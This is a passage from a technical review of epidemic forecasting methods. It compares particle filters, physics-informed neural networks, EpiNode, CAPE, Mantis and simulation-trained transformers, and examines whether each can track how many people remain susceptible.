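Andronico and colleagues used French records from 1985 to 2019, leaving out the 2009–10 pandemic season. They trained on 25 seasons and tested on eight. The modified filter had a better average weighted interval score than the ordinary filter, two Kalman filters, a seasonal autoregression and a forecast from historical averages, both for forecasts one to four weeks ahead and for the height and timing of the peak. Its score for the timing of the peak was a quarter of the ordinary filter's (lower is better). The ordinary filter consistently predicted a peak that was too early and too low. Three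 or four training seasons were enough to improve on it for most targets. The test was somewhat easier than real-time forecasting, because the method could use more seasons than a forecaster would have had at the time, and the figures were final rather than preliminary.

This method uses weekly reports to adjust each particle's S up to the forecast date, then gives more weight to particles whose S and R0 produce an ordinary season. If α is 1, a particle three standard deviations above the average for one week gets about 1/90 of the weight of an average particle, and about 1/8,000 after two such weeks. If a drifted influenza strain had made a large early epidemic likely, the filter would discard most of the particles that predicted it. Andronico and colleagues recommend against using past seasons in a pandemic, and suggest tracking how similar the current epidemic is to earlier ones.

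### Correcting a simulator's errors

A learned part can also adjust a compartmental model's output after the simulation has finished:

forecast = simulator's forecast + learned correction

To train the correction, a modeller runs the simulator for past dates, subtracts its forecasts from the observed values, and trains a network to predict the difference. DeepGLEAM, a COVID-19 model from 2021, uses this method to correct death forecasts from GLEAM, a simulator that links local populations through travel. A statistical model can also supply the correction. Andronico and colleagues describe an influenza model by Osthus and colleagues that adds a statistical term for the SIR model's systematic errors and estimates it partly from previous seasons. The influenza model did well in CDC's 2015–16 and 2016–17 forecasting challenges.

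A neural network that corrects a simulator's forecasts does not change S, the simulator's estimate of the number of susceptible people. Suppose S is too high, so the simulator's cases grow by 20% a week while real cases stay at 100. It forecasts 120, 144, 173 and 207 cases for the next four weeks. A network trained under these conditions learns to subtract about 20, 44, 73 and 107, which makes the corrected forecasts right. If a new variant then makes real cases grow by 20% a week, the simulator's forecasts become correct, but the corrected ones still show no growth. The network can adjust only after the new errors appear in its data.

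### Adding the equations to the training loss

A physics-informed neural network takes a date as input and gives S, I and R as outputs. During training it pays a penalty for breaking the transmission equations. For an SIR model, the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, is

loss = average of (predicted I − observed I)² + w × average of [(dS/dt + βSI)² + (dI/dt − βSI + γI)² + (dR/dt − γI)²]

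Each term in square brackets is zero when the network's curves obey the corresponding equation. The weight w sets how much the equations count relative to the data. Training adjusts β and γ together with the network. The equation terms need no observations, so the modeller can also apply them to future dates.

The network has to infer S from the equations because no data measure it directly. Su and colleagues tested when this works, using simulated epidemics. In an SIR epidemic, the forecasts were accurate whether the network had data on all three compartments or only on I. In an SIRS epidemic, where recovered people lose their immunity and return to S, the forecasts were accurate with data on all three compartments, but with data only on I the network got the unseen compartments and the long-term course of the epidemic wrong. The case curve does not show waning immunity, and the penalty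 was too weak to determine which of several possible histories was correct.

*EINNs* (Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to data that the equations leave out, such as mobility records and symptom surveys. Its COVID-19 version uses an SIR model with added compartments for exposed people and deaths, and lets the model's rates change over time. It contains a physics-informed network, which receives only the date and learns from reported deaths, and a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and receives 13 kinds of data.

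Training takes two steps:

1. Both networks train together. They fit the deaths, the physics-informed network also pays the equation penalty, and a further penalty pushes the recurrent network to produce similar outputs and internal values.
2. Rodríguez and colleagues freeze the earlier layers of both networks and train only the last ones, now applying the equation penalty to the recurrent network too.

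The penalty in step 2 depends on how fast the recurrent network's outputs change over time, but that network does not take the date as input in the way the equations require. Because the two networks' internal values are similar, Rodríguez and colleagues can use the rate from the physics-informed network instead. Only the recurrent network makes the final forecasts.

The tests covered forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for 47 US states and the whole country from September 2020 to March 2021, and of influenza-like illness in ten US regions from December 2017 to May 2018. The table gives the root mean square error divided by the average observed value.

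| Model | COVID-19, 1–4 weeks | COVID-19, 5–8 weeks | Influenza, 1–4 weeks | Influenza, 5–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EINN | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| Recurrent network alone | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Compartmental model alone | 2.35 | 7.14 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Last-value baseline | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Autoregression | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| LASSO regression with the extra data | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

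EINN did better than both of its components. But at five to eight weeks, where the equations were supposed to help most, its lead over simple methods was small for COVID-19, and the two regressions had lower errors for influenza. The equations did help with the shape of the curve. For COVID-19, the correlation between forecast and observed values over the eight weeks was 0.46 for EINN, compared with 0.08 for the recurrent network alone and 0.53 for the compartmental model.

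In five places during the rise of winter 2020–21, increasing the penalty's weight from 10 to 100 reduced the short-range error from 0.38 to 0.34 but raised the long-range error from 0.51 to 0.57.

The COVID-19 version also penalises any rise in S, which was reasonable for the test period because reinfection was rare. Rodríguez and colleagues say this period includes the Delta wave, but Delta became widespread in the United States only in the summer of 2021. Once Omicron made reinfection common, the same penalty would have pushed the network's estimates away from the true values.

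### SIR-INN: training once on simulated epidemics

Most physics-informed networks need retraining whenever new data arrive. Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* with SIR-INN, a network that takes β and γ as inputs along with the date. They trained it once, on solutions of the SIR equations for 1,068 pairs of β and γ, with a penalty for violating those equations. The trained network can produce the epidemic curve for any pair within the training range almost instantly.

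Each week, a statistical search finds the values of β and γ, and the position on the curve, that best fit the last five weeks of data. Each forecast holds the rates constant, but they can change from one forecast to the next during the season.

In the network's training curves, one person in a million is infected at the start and everyone else is susceptible. For Italian influenza, the search estimated an R0 of 1.13 in 2023–24 and 1.14 in 2024–25. These are estimates of R0 times the initial susceptible fraction, because case counts cannot separate the two. The network therefore cannot show what would happen if a drifted strain reduced immunity.

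For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, SIR-INN's weighted interval score was 14% lower than the baseline's in 2023–24 and 20% lower in 2024–25. Its intervals were too narrow, with the 90% intervals containing only 39% of outcomes in the first season and 58% in the second. Rama and colleagues also compared it with the models in Influcast, the Italian forecast hub, for 2023–24. On the hub's relative scale, where the baseline scores 1 and lower is better, SIR-INN scored 0.98, against 0.57 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the best compartmental model. The comparison is rough, because the hub's scores included regional forecasts and SIR-INN's did not.

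### The same equations with and without a network

A neural network trained with an equation penalty might forecast well because of the network or because of the equations. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects by giving both kinds of model the same equations. These divide the population into 16 age groups and into susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and dead compartments. The equations use fixed values for the infectious period, the fatality rates and the contacts between age groups.

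Like SIR-INN, the network was trained only once. Rama and colleagues trained it on solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of R0 and the average delay in reporting deaths. The compartmental model simulates the same equations with randomness and keeps the parameter values whose simulations come closest to the data. Each week, both models estimate R0 from all the data so far, with more weight on recent weeks, and forecast the next four weeks. Neither uses information about lockdowns or mobility.

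Rama and colleagues tested them on four simulated epidemics and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from February to July 2020. The simulated epidemics had an R0 of 1.5 or 2.0 and started with 1,000 people infected and everyone else susceptible. Their weekly counts included random noise. The table gives the weighted interval score divided by that of a last-value baseline, and the share of outcomes that fell inside the 90% intervals.

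| Test | Network, score | Compartmental, score | Network, inside 90% interval | Compartmental, inside 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5, more noise | 0.35 | 0.27 | 59% | 94% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2.0, more noise | 0.21 | 0.16 | 52% | 96% |
| London, all past data | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% |
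| London, last five weeks only | 2.21 | 3.84 | 62% | 36% |

On the simulated epidemics, both models had far lower errors than the baseline, and the compartmental model was more accurate than the network. Its lead was largest one week ahead and mostly smaller at longer horizons. But when Rama and colleagues fitted both models to each complete epidemic, the network's estimates of R0 were within about 1% of the true value, slightly closer than the compartmental model's.

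The network's intervals were too narrow, partly because its fitting method assumes Poisson noise. In a week with 100,000 infections, Poisson noise has a standard deviation of about 300, or 0.3%, but the noise in the simulated data had a standard deviation of about 10%. Much of the random variation was therefore fitted as if it were signal. The compartmental model's intervals were wider because they also included chance variation in how an epidemic spreads.

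In London, both models did much worse than a baseline that repeats the last value. The network scored better than the compartmental model overall, and its lead grew from one week ahead (1.93 versus 2.11) to four weeks ahead (3.25 versus 5.02). Around the peak, both models' one-week forecasts were about twice the actual number of deaths, and their three- and four-week forecasts were four to seven times the actual number. The baseline's 90% intervals contained 79% of the outcomes, about twice as many as either model's intervals did.

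Most of this failure comes from the equations. Like the early SIR projections of COVID-19, both models assume fixed contacts, so only the depletion of susceptible people can end an epidemic. The effect of the lockdown was therefore fitted as immunity. Rama and colleagues also restricted R0 to between 1.3 and 3. Even at 1.3, an epidemic would infect about 42% of an evenly mixed city. By the last week of the test, both models estimated R0 at about 1.64 and Re at about 0.74. Dividing Re by R0 gives a susceptible fraction of 0.45, which means that 55% of Londoners would already have been infected. The estimate for New York, which had a much deadlier first wave, was about 30%.

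Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have done better in London because it can follow epidemics that depart from the equations. Their design gives a reason to doubt this. The network had learned only from solutions of these equations, and its weights did not change when it received London's data, so it could produce little else. Other differences between the two methods could explain the gap. The models represent the start of the epidemic and measure the fit to past data differently. For the network, Rama and colleagues also ran the fitting procedure 100 times each week and kept the run that best matched the past.

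The simulated tests cannot show how either model performs when its equations are wrong, because the same equations generated the data. The London test covers only one wave in one city. Together, the tests show that knowing the correct equations is a great advantage, and that a network that has learned the wrong equations is little better than a simulation of them.

### Solving the equations with a learned transmission rate

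In the strictest design, the equations always hold, but the network can change the rates within them. A differential equation with a neural network in place of an unknown part is called a universal differential equation. For an SIRS epidemic:

dS/dt = −β(t)SI + δ(t)R

dI/dt = β(t)SI − γ(t)I

dR/dt = γ(t)I − δ(t)R

The network supplies the transmission rate β, the recovery rate γ and the rate of waning immunity δ. A modeller trains it by solving the equations with its current rates, comparing the resulting I with the data, and working back through the solution to find which changes to the network would reduce the error. S follows from the equations and its starting value.

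Su and colleagues trained a model of this type on the infection curve I alone. It accurately reproduced a simulated SIRS epidemic, including the part after the training period. But it did not predict the later waves in real influenza-like illness data. They attribute this to influences such as seasons and waning immunity, which the model cannot identify from that curve alone.

Their own model, EpiNode, tries to solve the problem by giving the network a forecast of the seasonal pattern. It works as follows:

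1. It splits the past infection curve into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder.
2. It extends each part into the future. The trend continues in a straight line, the seasonal pattern repeats its last cycle, and the remainder stays at its past average.
3. Three neural ODEs, one for each part, process these curves together with some of their earlier values.
4. Another network combines the results into β, γ and δ and keeps each rate within limits that Su and colleagues set in advance.
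5. The SIRS equations turn the rates into S, I and R. After each step, EpiNode mixes 10% of the previous state into the new one for stability.

The mixing in step 5 prevents EpiNode from solving its equations exactly. Each step makes only 90% of the change the equations specify, so a recovery rate of 0.5 a week acts like 0.45. The ratio of β to γ is unaffected.

Su and colleagues compared EpiNode with at least ten other models on four simulated datasets and one real one. The table gives the root mean square error of the forecast of I, expressed as a fraction.

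| Data | EpiNode | Best other model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated SIRS, constant rates | 0.0022 | 0.0046 | 52% |
| Simulated SIRS, periodically changing rates | 0.0195 | 0.0247 | 21% |
| Simulated SIR | 0.0223 | 0.0305 | 27% |
| Simulated SEIRS (SIRS with an incubation period) | 0.0041 | 0.0111 | 63% |
| Influenza-like illness, US Region 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0209 | 56% |

Other than EpiNode, the best model was an adapted EINN on the periodic SIRS and SIR data and a type of neural ODE on the remaining three datasets. EpiNode also predicted the week of the influenza peak correctly on average, but underestimated the peak by 1.8 percentage points.

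The influenza result is less conclusive than the table suggests. The data run from July 2022 to July 2025, and Su and colleagues trained on the first 70%, so the training period includes two winters and the test is one forecast of the third. Repeating the previous winter's curve would be an obvious baseline, especially because EpiNode builds its seasonal signal this way, but it is not among the models they list. Without it, we can't tell how much of EpiNode's lead comes from the equations and how much from the repetition.

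The other models were also at a disadvantage because Su and colleagues left them at their default settings, but tuned several of EpiNode's settings for each dataset. Five of the other models put the influenza peak exactly 28 weeks late. Such different methods are unlikely to make the same error by chance, so their forecasts probably just drifted upwards to the end of the test period.

EpiNode did well in Regions 4 and 6, where the seasons were regular, but underestimated the rise in Regions 7 and 10, where the peaks had changed more abruptly. This is consistent with its method, which projects the next season from the last one. A pandemic, or a summer wave after a missed winter, as happened with RSV, would be a much harder test.

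### Does EpiNode know how many people are susceptible?

EpiNode assumes that everyone who is not infected at the start is susceptible:

S at the start = 1 − I at the start

EpiNode always starts with S close to 1. This is reasonable for a new disease, but not for influenza in July 2022, when most adults had some immunity from earlier infections or vaccines. Su and colleagues report that EpiNode recovered the hidden S and R in their simulated data, which it could do only if the simulated epidemics also began with S close to 1. Those tests therefore cannot show how EpiNode performs when S starts lower.

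Another problem is that the influenza data record the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, whereas I in the equations is the share of the population that is infectious. One model's forecast fell 6.3 percentage points short of the peak, so the series that Su and colleagues used as I must have reached at least 6.3%. In the influenza example with an R0 of 1.9, fewer than 1% of people are infectious at the peak. If I is several times too large, so is the depletion of susceptible people in the model. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided this by including a conversion between infections and doctor visits in EINN.

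The learned rates are not reliable evidence about transmission or immunity either. Su and colleagues checked how often EpiNode's rates moved in the same direction as the true ones in the simulation with changing rates. The directions matched 67% of the time for β, 51% for γ and 41% for δ, where guessing would give about 50%. Su and colleagues also report that the rates stayed within realistic ranges, but the limits in step 4 guarantee that.

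### How a flexible transmission rate can hide an error in S

In London, models with a constant transmission rate overestimated the depletion of the susceptible population because they could not represent a fall in the transmission rate. If the transmission rate can change freely, a model can underestimate depletion by fitting its effects as a fall in that rate.

The SIR equations show why the data cannot rule this out. New infections per day, βSI, equal the daily change in I plus recoveries. Solving for β gives

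β(t) = (dI/dt + γI) / (S × I)

For any assumed starting value of S large enough that S does not run out, this formula gives a transmission rate that reproduces the infection curve exactly. The infection curve does not determine the product of R0 and the starting S when β is free to vary, although Bergström and colleagues proved that it does when β is constant.

Suppose a population is half immune when an epidemic begins, as in population B in the earlier example. The true R0 is 3, the infectious period is five days and β stays at 0.6 per day. A modeller knows the exact number of infections but assumes everyone is susceptible at the start. The table shows the transmission rate that a flexible model would learn.

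| Share infected in this epidemic | True S | True β | Assumed S | Learned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 17% (the peak) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 29% (the end) | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The model fits the infection curve perfectly, but its estimate of transmission falls by 41% when nothing about transmission has changed. Limits on β and penalties for abrupt changes would not prevent this error, because the learned curve is smooth and its values are plausible.

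The forecasts depend on what the modeller assumes β will do next. At the peak, a modeller who holds β at 0.24 would forecast that another 21% of the population will be infected, when the true figure is 12%. After the epidemic, a modeller might attribute the fall in β to the season or to temporary precautions and let β return to 0.30. The model would then have an Re of 1.06 and forecast a second wave. The true Re is 0.63, so no wave can start.

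A network can still forecast well with the wrong S if every epidemic follows the same pattern. It learns that β falls after each wave begins, and this fall has the same effect as depletion, much like the negative weights in Lau and colleagues' measles regression. The forecasts fail when immunity changes without producing cases. Suppose the immunity from this epidemic has worn off by the following year, returning the true S to 0.5, and a vaccination campaign then protects 10% of the population. The true S is now 0.4, Re starts at 1.2 and the epidemic infects 13% of people. A model whose S has returned to 1 and that repeats last year's transmission rates forecasts 29% again.

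Information about immunity would correct this, but more case data from the same epidemic would not. If an antibody survey had shown beforehand that half the population was susceptible, the same network would have learned a constant β of 0.6. Using vaccination records to lower S to 0.4 would then have made the forecast correct.

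## Can a network learn how diseases spread from simulated outbreaks?

SIR-INN was trained on 1,068 simulated epidemics, all of which began with almost everyone susceptible. A simulator can just as easily start an epidemic in a half-immune population, let immunity fade over a year or cut contacts halfway through a wave. Surveillance records hold few examples of such events and never include how many people are susceptible. Several groups have therefore trained networks on many varied simulations and then given them real case counts. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* describes the goal of a single pretrained model that captures what epidemics of different diseases have in common and needs little data on a new one.

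### From simulator to forecast

Mantis, a model from the University of Michigan, shows how the method works. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, describe these steps:

1. Draw a disease and a population at random. For a respiratory infection, the average infectious period is 3–10 days, immunity lasts 133–1,000 days on average, and the population has between 50,000 and 40 million people. In the version for mosquito-borne diseases, 0–70% of people are immune at the start.
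2. Simulate 2,000 days. New infections lower S, and people whose immunity has worn off raise it again.
3. Turn the true infections into the data a health agency would see. In most simulations, the agency records only 5–40% of cases at first and 25–85% later, as testing expands. Reports arrive late and drop at weekends.
4. Give the network part of this distorted record and train it to forecast what comes next.
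5. Give the trained network a real series, without changing its weights.

In step 4 the network forecasts quantiles, values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability τ. If the forecast is q and the outcome is y, the training error is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, the loss for an outcome above the forecast q is nine times the loss for one equally far below it. This pushes q up until only a tenth of outcomes exceed it. After enough training, the network's forecast approximates the range of outcomes in simulations whose past resembled the input series.

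The forecast therefore depends on how often the simulator draws each level of immunity. In the earlier example, a town's two epidemics have identical early case curves, but half the population is susceptible in one and a quarter in the other. If 70 of every 100 simulations with this early curve have the higher S and peak at 200 cases a day, and the other 30 peak at 100, the median forecast is 200. If the designer had drawn the lower S in 70 simulations instead, the same real cases would produce a median forecast of 100. The mix of simulations works like a Bayesian prior, and running more of them doesn't show which value of S is true.

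In 2019, Wang, Chen and Marathe built an early version, called DEFSI, for seasonal influenza. They trained a recurrent network with two branches on simulated seasons. One branch processed recent weeks of the current season, and the other processed the same part of earlier seasons. Later projects extended the idea to many diseases.

### CAPE

*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* describes CAPE, which learns from outbreaks simulated with compartmental models that a program generates. The program combines up to 12 compartments using 28 rules for moving between them, including vaccination and the waning of both vaccine protection and natural immunity. It samples R0 values between 1.1 and 18.

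During training, CAPE predicts the simulated epidemic's infections, Re and other compartments, including S, which could not be a training target with real surveillance data. When it forecasts a real series, CAPE runs repeatedly, each time switching off a random selection of compartments other than S and I. The spread of the results gives a measure of uncertainty.

CAPE's developers tested it on historical US records of 17 diseases. When trained only on simulations, CAPE had an average mean squared error of 0.161. Further training on data from seven real diseases reduced this to 0.154. ARIMA, the best of the other models trained or fitted on the records, averaged 0.235.

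Most of that lead comes from influenza, on which ARIMA's error was 1.725, several times CAPE's. Without influenza, the average errors are 0.143 for CAPE trained only on simulations, 0.137 for CAPE trained with the extra real data as well, and 0.142 for ARIMA. For measles, where the depletion of susceptible people is easiest to see, CAPE's squared error was 10% lower than ARIMA's and its absolute error was almost the same.

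Better evidence that hidden compartments help comes from a test on six diseases. A version that learned only from simulated infections had an average error of 1.047. The error fell to 0.400 when the developers added the other compartments, but they also changed the network's design in this step, so the gain may not come entirely from the extra information. The real-world tests scored only reported cases, so they don't show whether CAPE's estimate of S was right.

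### Mantis

Mantis is much larger, with about 150 million parameters, and was trained on more than 400 million simulated days. It takes as input up to 112 weeks of history, along with the population size and type of transmission. It can also use a related series, such as hospital admissions when forecasting deaths.

The table gives forecast errors from the main comparison, relative to a last-value baseline. For COVID-19, the best alternative comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For the other diseases, it is the best of up to three models that Dudley and colleagues built and refitted at each forecast date: exponential smoothing, a seasonal ARIMA and a small recurrent network.

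| Target | Mantis, absolute error | Best alternative, absolute error | Mantis, WIS | Best alternative, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Influenza admissions, Michigan regions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Influenza-like illness, US states | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Dengue, Brazil | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Smallpox, US states | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
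| Scarlet fever, US states | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Hepatitis B, US states | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The COVID-19 result is the most impressive because the competition was strongest. From April 2020 to November 2021, Mantis had a slightly lower absolute error than the hub's ensemble but a slightly higher WIS. UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model that its team refitted every week, was almost as good, with 0.67 and 0.63 on the same two measures. Dudley and colleagues tried to give Mantis only the data available on each forecast date, including any errors, so this test is stricter than most backtests.

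They also report that Mantis's relative error eight weeks ahead was lower than every hub model's at four weeks. That comparison favors Mantis because relative error is measured against a last-value forecast, which usually gets worse with time and is easier to beat at eight weeks. But Mantis's actual error at eight weeks was also lower than the median hub model's at four, which is stronger evidence of its accuracy.

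Two further experiments tested what Mantis needs to work. In one, Dudley and colleagues trained a recurrent network with DEFSI's design on the same simulations. It had about 200 times fewer parameters than Mantis, and its error on COVID-19 deaths was 89% higher. If Mantis's error is 0.65 times that of the baseline, which repeats the last value, the smaller network's error is about 1.23 times the baseline's.

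In one test, researchers trained the Mantis network only on real COVID-19 data, adding more as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262% higher than that of the simulation-trained version and about 2.35 times the baseline's. A small recurrent network that also learned only from real data had an error 1.37 times the baseline's. A network with 150 million parameters needs far more than a few months of data, so the result mainly shows that simulations can supply enough. Training the same network on an equal number of artificial curves unrelated to disease would test whether the epidemic equations behind the simulations matter.

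### Hepatitis B and dengue

Dudley and colleagues chose hepatitis B because it differs from everything in Mantis's training data. In the simulations, everyone recovers and the average recovery time is at most 10 days, whereas hepatitis B can persist for years. Mantis still scored well, and they conclude that it generalises across different kinds of epidemic. They also caution that hepatitis B cases are stable and noisy, with little outbreak structure. The four models had similar absolute errors, from 0.82 to 0.86 times the baseline's. A method that smooths out noise would do well on such data without learning anything about transmission.

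Dengue in the Brazilian state of Alagoas is a harder test because it comes in large outbreaks. Mantis predicted the height of the 2004 surge accurately but placed it 18 weeks too early, which Dudley and colleagues blame on the lack of additional data series. A health agency acting on the forecast would have prepared more than four months too early. Predicting when an outbreak will happen requires information about mosquito numbers and how many people are susceptible, as well as how large outbreaks tend to be.

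Additional data can also make forecasts worse. In the simulations used to train Mantis, hospital admissions always come before deaths. Mantis did unusually badly in Vermont, where recorded COVID-19 admissions lagged behind deaths.

### Preparing for a disease with no history

At the start of a pandemic, a forecaster has no record of the new disease and has to train on something else. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting*, compared the options for COVID-19 using only training data that would have existed on 1 January 2020. They trained the same small transformer on four sets of data:

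- 2,167 real series for other diseases, including influenza, RSV and tuberculosis
- about 36,600 simulated series of total cases
- a similar number of simulated series for individual variants
- all of these together

Osthus and colleagues used a simulator, MutAntiGen, that tracks individual people and the viruses each has had. Viruses mutate, and people are less protected against variants that differ more from those they have already had. The team tried 4,000 combinations of parameters, and 815 ran to completion. They kept the 151 in which new variants displaced old ones and ran each 20 times with different random events. They then distorted the results with noise, outliers and changes in speed.

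The network uses the last 20 weeks of cases to forecast the next four. Each trained network made two sets of forecasts for US states from June 2020 to December 2022. The first used total cases, and for the second, Osthus and colleagues multiplied total cases by each variant's share of sequenced samples, forecast each variant separately and added up the results. If a state has 1,000 cases in a week and 10% of samples belong to a new variant, the new variant's series has 100 cases that week and the other variants' series have 900 in total.

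Training on simulations generally gave better forecasts than training on real series of other diseases, and training on both was better still. These differences mostly remained when every network learned from the same number of examples. Adding data on variants also improved the forecasts, whichever training data the network had. The relative WIS ranged from 0.77, for the network trained on real series and given total cases, to 0.63, for the network trained on all the data and given variants.

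Over the period that overlaps with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's evaluation, four of the eight combinations beat the hub ensemble's 0.81. Only 7 of the hub's 22 models had beaten the last-value baseline. But the hub's teams worked with preliminary counts, while Osthus and colleagues used figures as they stood in September 2023 and ignored the delay in publishing genome sequences. They acknowledge that their variant forecasts could not have been made in real time and that their results are a best case.

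The network has about 1.1 million parameters, close to the 0.75 million of the recurrent network that performed very badly in the Mantis experiment. The two networks have different targets, but this suggests that a simulation-trained forecaster does not have to be huge. Adding training data stopped helping after about a million examples.

To find out why simulations helped, Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell simulated series from real series of other diseases. When they gave it new data from COVID-19, it classed over 90% of the 20-week windows as simulated. They conclude that COVID-19 behaved more like the simulations than like past respiratory diseases. Part of the resemblance may be superficial, because they describe the real training series as fairly noisy, and the classifier could have used that noise to separate the two groups.

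### Can these networks count susceptible people?

A network could forecast well by learning the typical shape of a wave, without estimating how many people remain to be infected. Osthus and colleagues' network largely has to work this way, because before each forecast they divide the 20 weeks of cases by the largest value and give the network no population size. It therefore receives the same input from an outbreak that has infected 1% of a state as from one of the same shape that has infected 40%. The simple two-week autoregression had the same limitation.

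Mantis has more information because it receives the population size and up to 112 weeks of cases. It could in principle add up past infections, but it would have to estimate the reporting rate. Its simulations cover reporting rates from 5% to 85%, so a million recorded cases could mean anywhere from about 1.2 million to 20 million infections.

What a network can learn about S also depends on which processes change S in its simulations. All four simulators include depletion but differ in other ways.

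| Simulator | Waning immunity | Variants that escape immunity | Changes in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE's | in some simulations | no | in some, transmission slows as infections rise |
| Mantis's, for respiratory diseases | in 90% of simulations | no | in 25%, a policy cuts contact when cases pass a threshold |
| Reservoir | yes, by default | no | closures, on fixed dates or when infections pass a threshold |
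| MutAntiGen, as Osthus and colleagues ran it | no | yes | no |

*Reservoir* is a public simulator and dataset from Mantis's developers, with 500,000 simulated outbreaks that cover a billion days in total. Users can set how long immunity lasts and what share of people start with it. The developers list the lack of behavioural feedback among its limitations.

In Mantis's simulations and in Reservoir, a new wave can start because the transmission rate changes on a random date. The rise looks like one caused by a new variant, but the change doesn't alter the susceptible fraction, S. Suppose S has fallen to 0.4 and R0 is 2.5, so Re is 1. If the transmission rate then rises by half, Re becomes 1.5 and the new wave infects 23% of the population. If a variant instead escapes enough immunity to raise S to 0.6, Re is also 1.5 and the early curve is the same, but the wave infects 35%. A network that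 has trained only on the first kind of wave and has learned to estimate S from past infections would underestimate the second.

The range of R0 in the simulations may be another limit. The transmission and recovery rates listed for Mantis's respiratory simulations imply an R0 of at most about 2.35 before seasonal changes and superspreading, far below the R0 of around 15 for measles.

MutAntiGen simulates immune escape, but the forecasts give little sign that the network learned it. Osthus and colleagues split each state's record into phases and found that variant data helped most just before and during declines. The data made little difference before and during rises, when total-case models often had slightly lower absolute errors. If the network had learned to recognise escape, variant data should have improved its forecasts before rises. Learning this is difficult because the network receives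 data on one variant at a time, with no information about immunity from the others. By contrast, the Australian group that predicted the BA.5 wave put the variant's transmission advantage directly into its equations.

Osthus and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for why forecasting variants separately helps during declines, which is that one variant's cases follow a more predictable curve than a mixture's. At the peak of New Mexico's first Omicron wave, forecasts based on total cases were flat or fell slightly, while those based on each variant's cases correctly fell steeply.

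### Hindsight in the simulators

Dudley and colleagues emphasise that Mantis trained on no COVID-19 data. This is true of case counts, but its designers knew how the pandemic had gone. They took their ranges for waning immunity and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious) from COVID-19 studies published in 2022 and 2023. Their simulations also include expanding testing, several waves and policies that start and stop as case numbers rise and fall. Early SIR projections in 2020 went wrong because they left out changes in contact, so a simulator designed that January might well have left them out too.

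Mantis did better than its competitors on scarlet fever from 1910 to 1950 and smallpox from 1925 to 1933, where knowledge of COVID-19 would help less. However, these historical tests compared it with only three simple models and excluded most states because of missing data.

Osthus and colleagues have a stronger defence against the charge of hindsight. They used MutAntiGen, which dates from 2015 and has default settings that represent influenza, and they widened the parameter ranges using other viruses such as measles, dengue and Zika. They kept only simulations in which variants replaced one another. COVID-19 made that choice look obvious, but influenza had given modellers a reason to make it before 2020.

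Live forecasts avoid the problem because the model's designers can't know the outcome in advance. Mantis's developers wrote that the model was contributing to a new local forecasting hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 respiratory season and would also join CDC's hub. *Reservoir*, published in August 2026, reports that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis and that it was accurate on 16 diseases. Neither paper gives scores for live forecasts.

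### Has any test isolated a change in susceptibility?

None of these comparisons changes S while keeping everything else the same. Mantis's COVID-19 test ended in November 2021, just before Omicron spread widely. Its test on influenza-like illness ran from 2013 to 2025, including the winter of 2020–21, when influenza almost disappeared, and the seasons after it. Results from those later seasons could show whether Mantis handles a build-up of susceptible people, but Dudley and colleagues report one average for the whole period.

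Osthus and colleagues' test included Omicron. Around January 2022, a few of their models briefly had a higher absolute error than the last-value baseline, averaged over all forecasts since June 2020. A few weeks can move a 19-month average only if the errors in those weeks are very large. Omicron also changed testing and behaviour, so even a separate score for that winter would not isolate the effect of immune escape.

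Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far Mantis can generalise, and that it inherits any systematic errors in its simulators. They call for research into when simulation-trained models fail. Osthus and colleagues consider simulated data and genome sequences practical tools that forecasters have underused, but say that further progress will probably need more realistic simulators. Reservoir records the true number of susceptible people on every simulated day, so researchers could use it to test one way these models might fail. They could give a network pairs of outbreaks with similar recent cases but different numbers of susceptible people, then check whether its forecast intervals are wide enough to contain both outcomes.

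## Do language models and prediction markets anticipate the course of an epidemic?

A large language model's training text includes epidemiology textbooks, so the model can write out the SIR equations even though they aren't built into it. It can also use a news report about a new variant, which a network trained only on case counts cannot. People who bet on disease outcomes can use both kinds of information too. In tests from 2026, the best language models forecast an epidemic well when the prompt told them how many people were susceptible. Betting markets did worse than standard forecasts.

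### Forecasting a simulated epidemic

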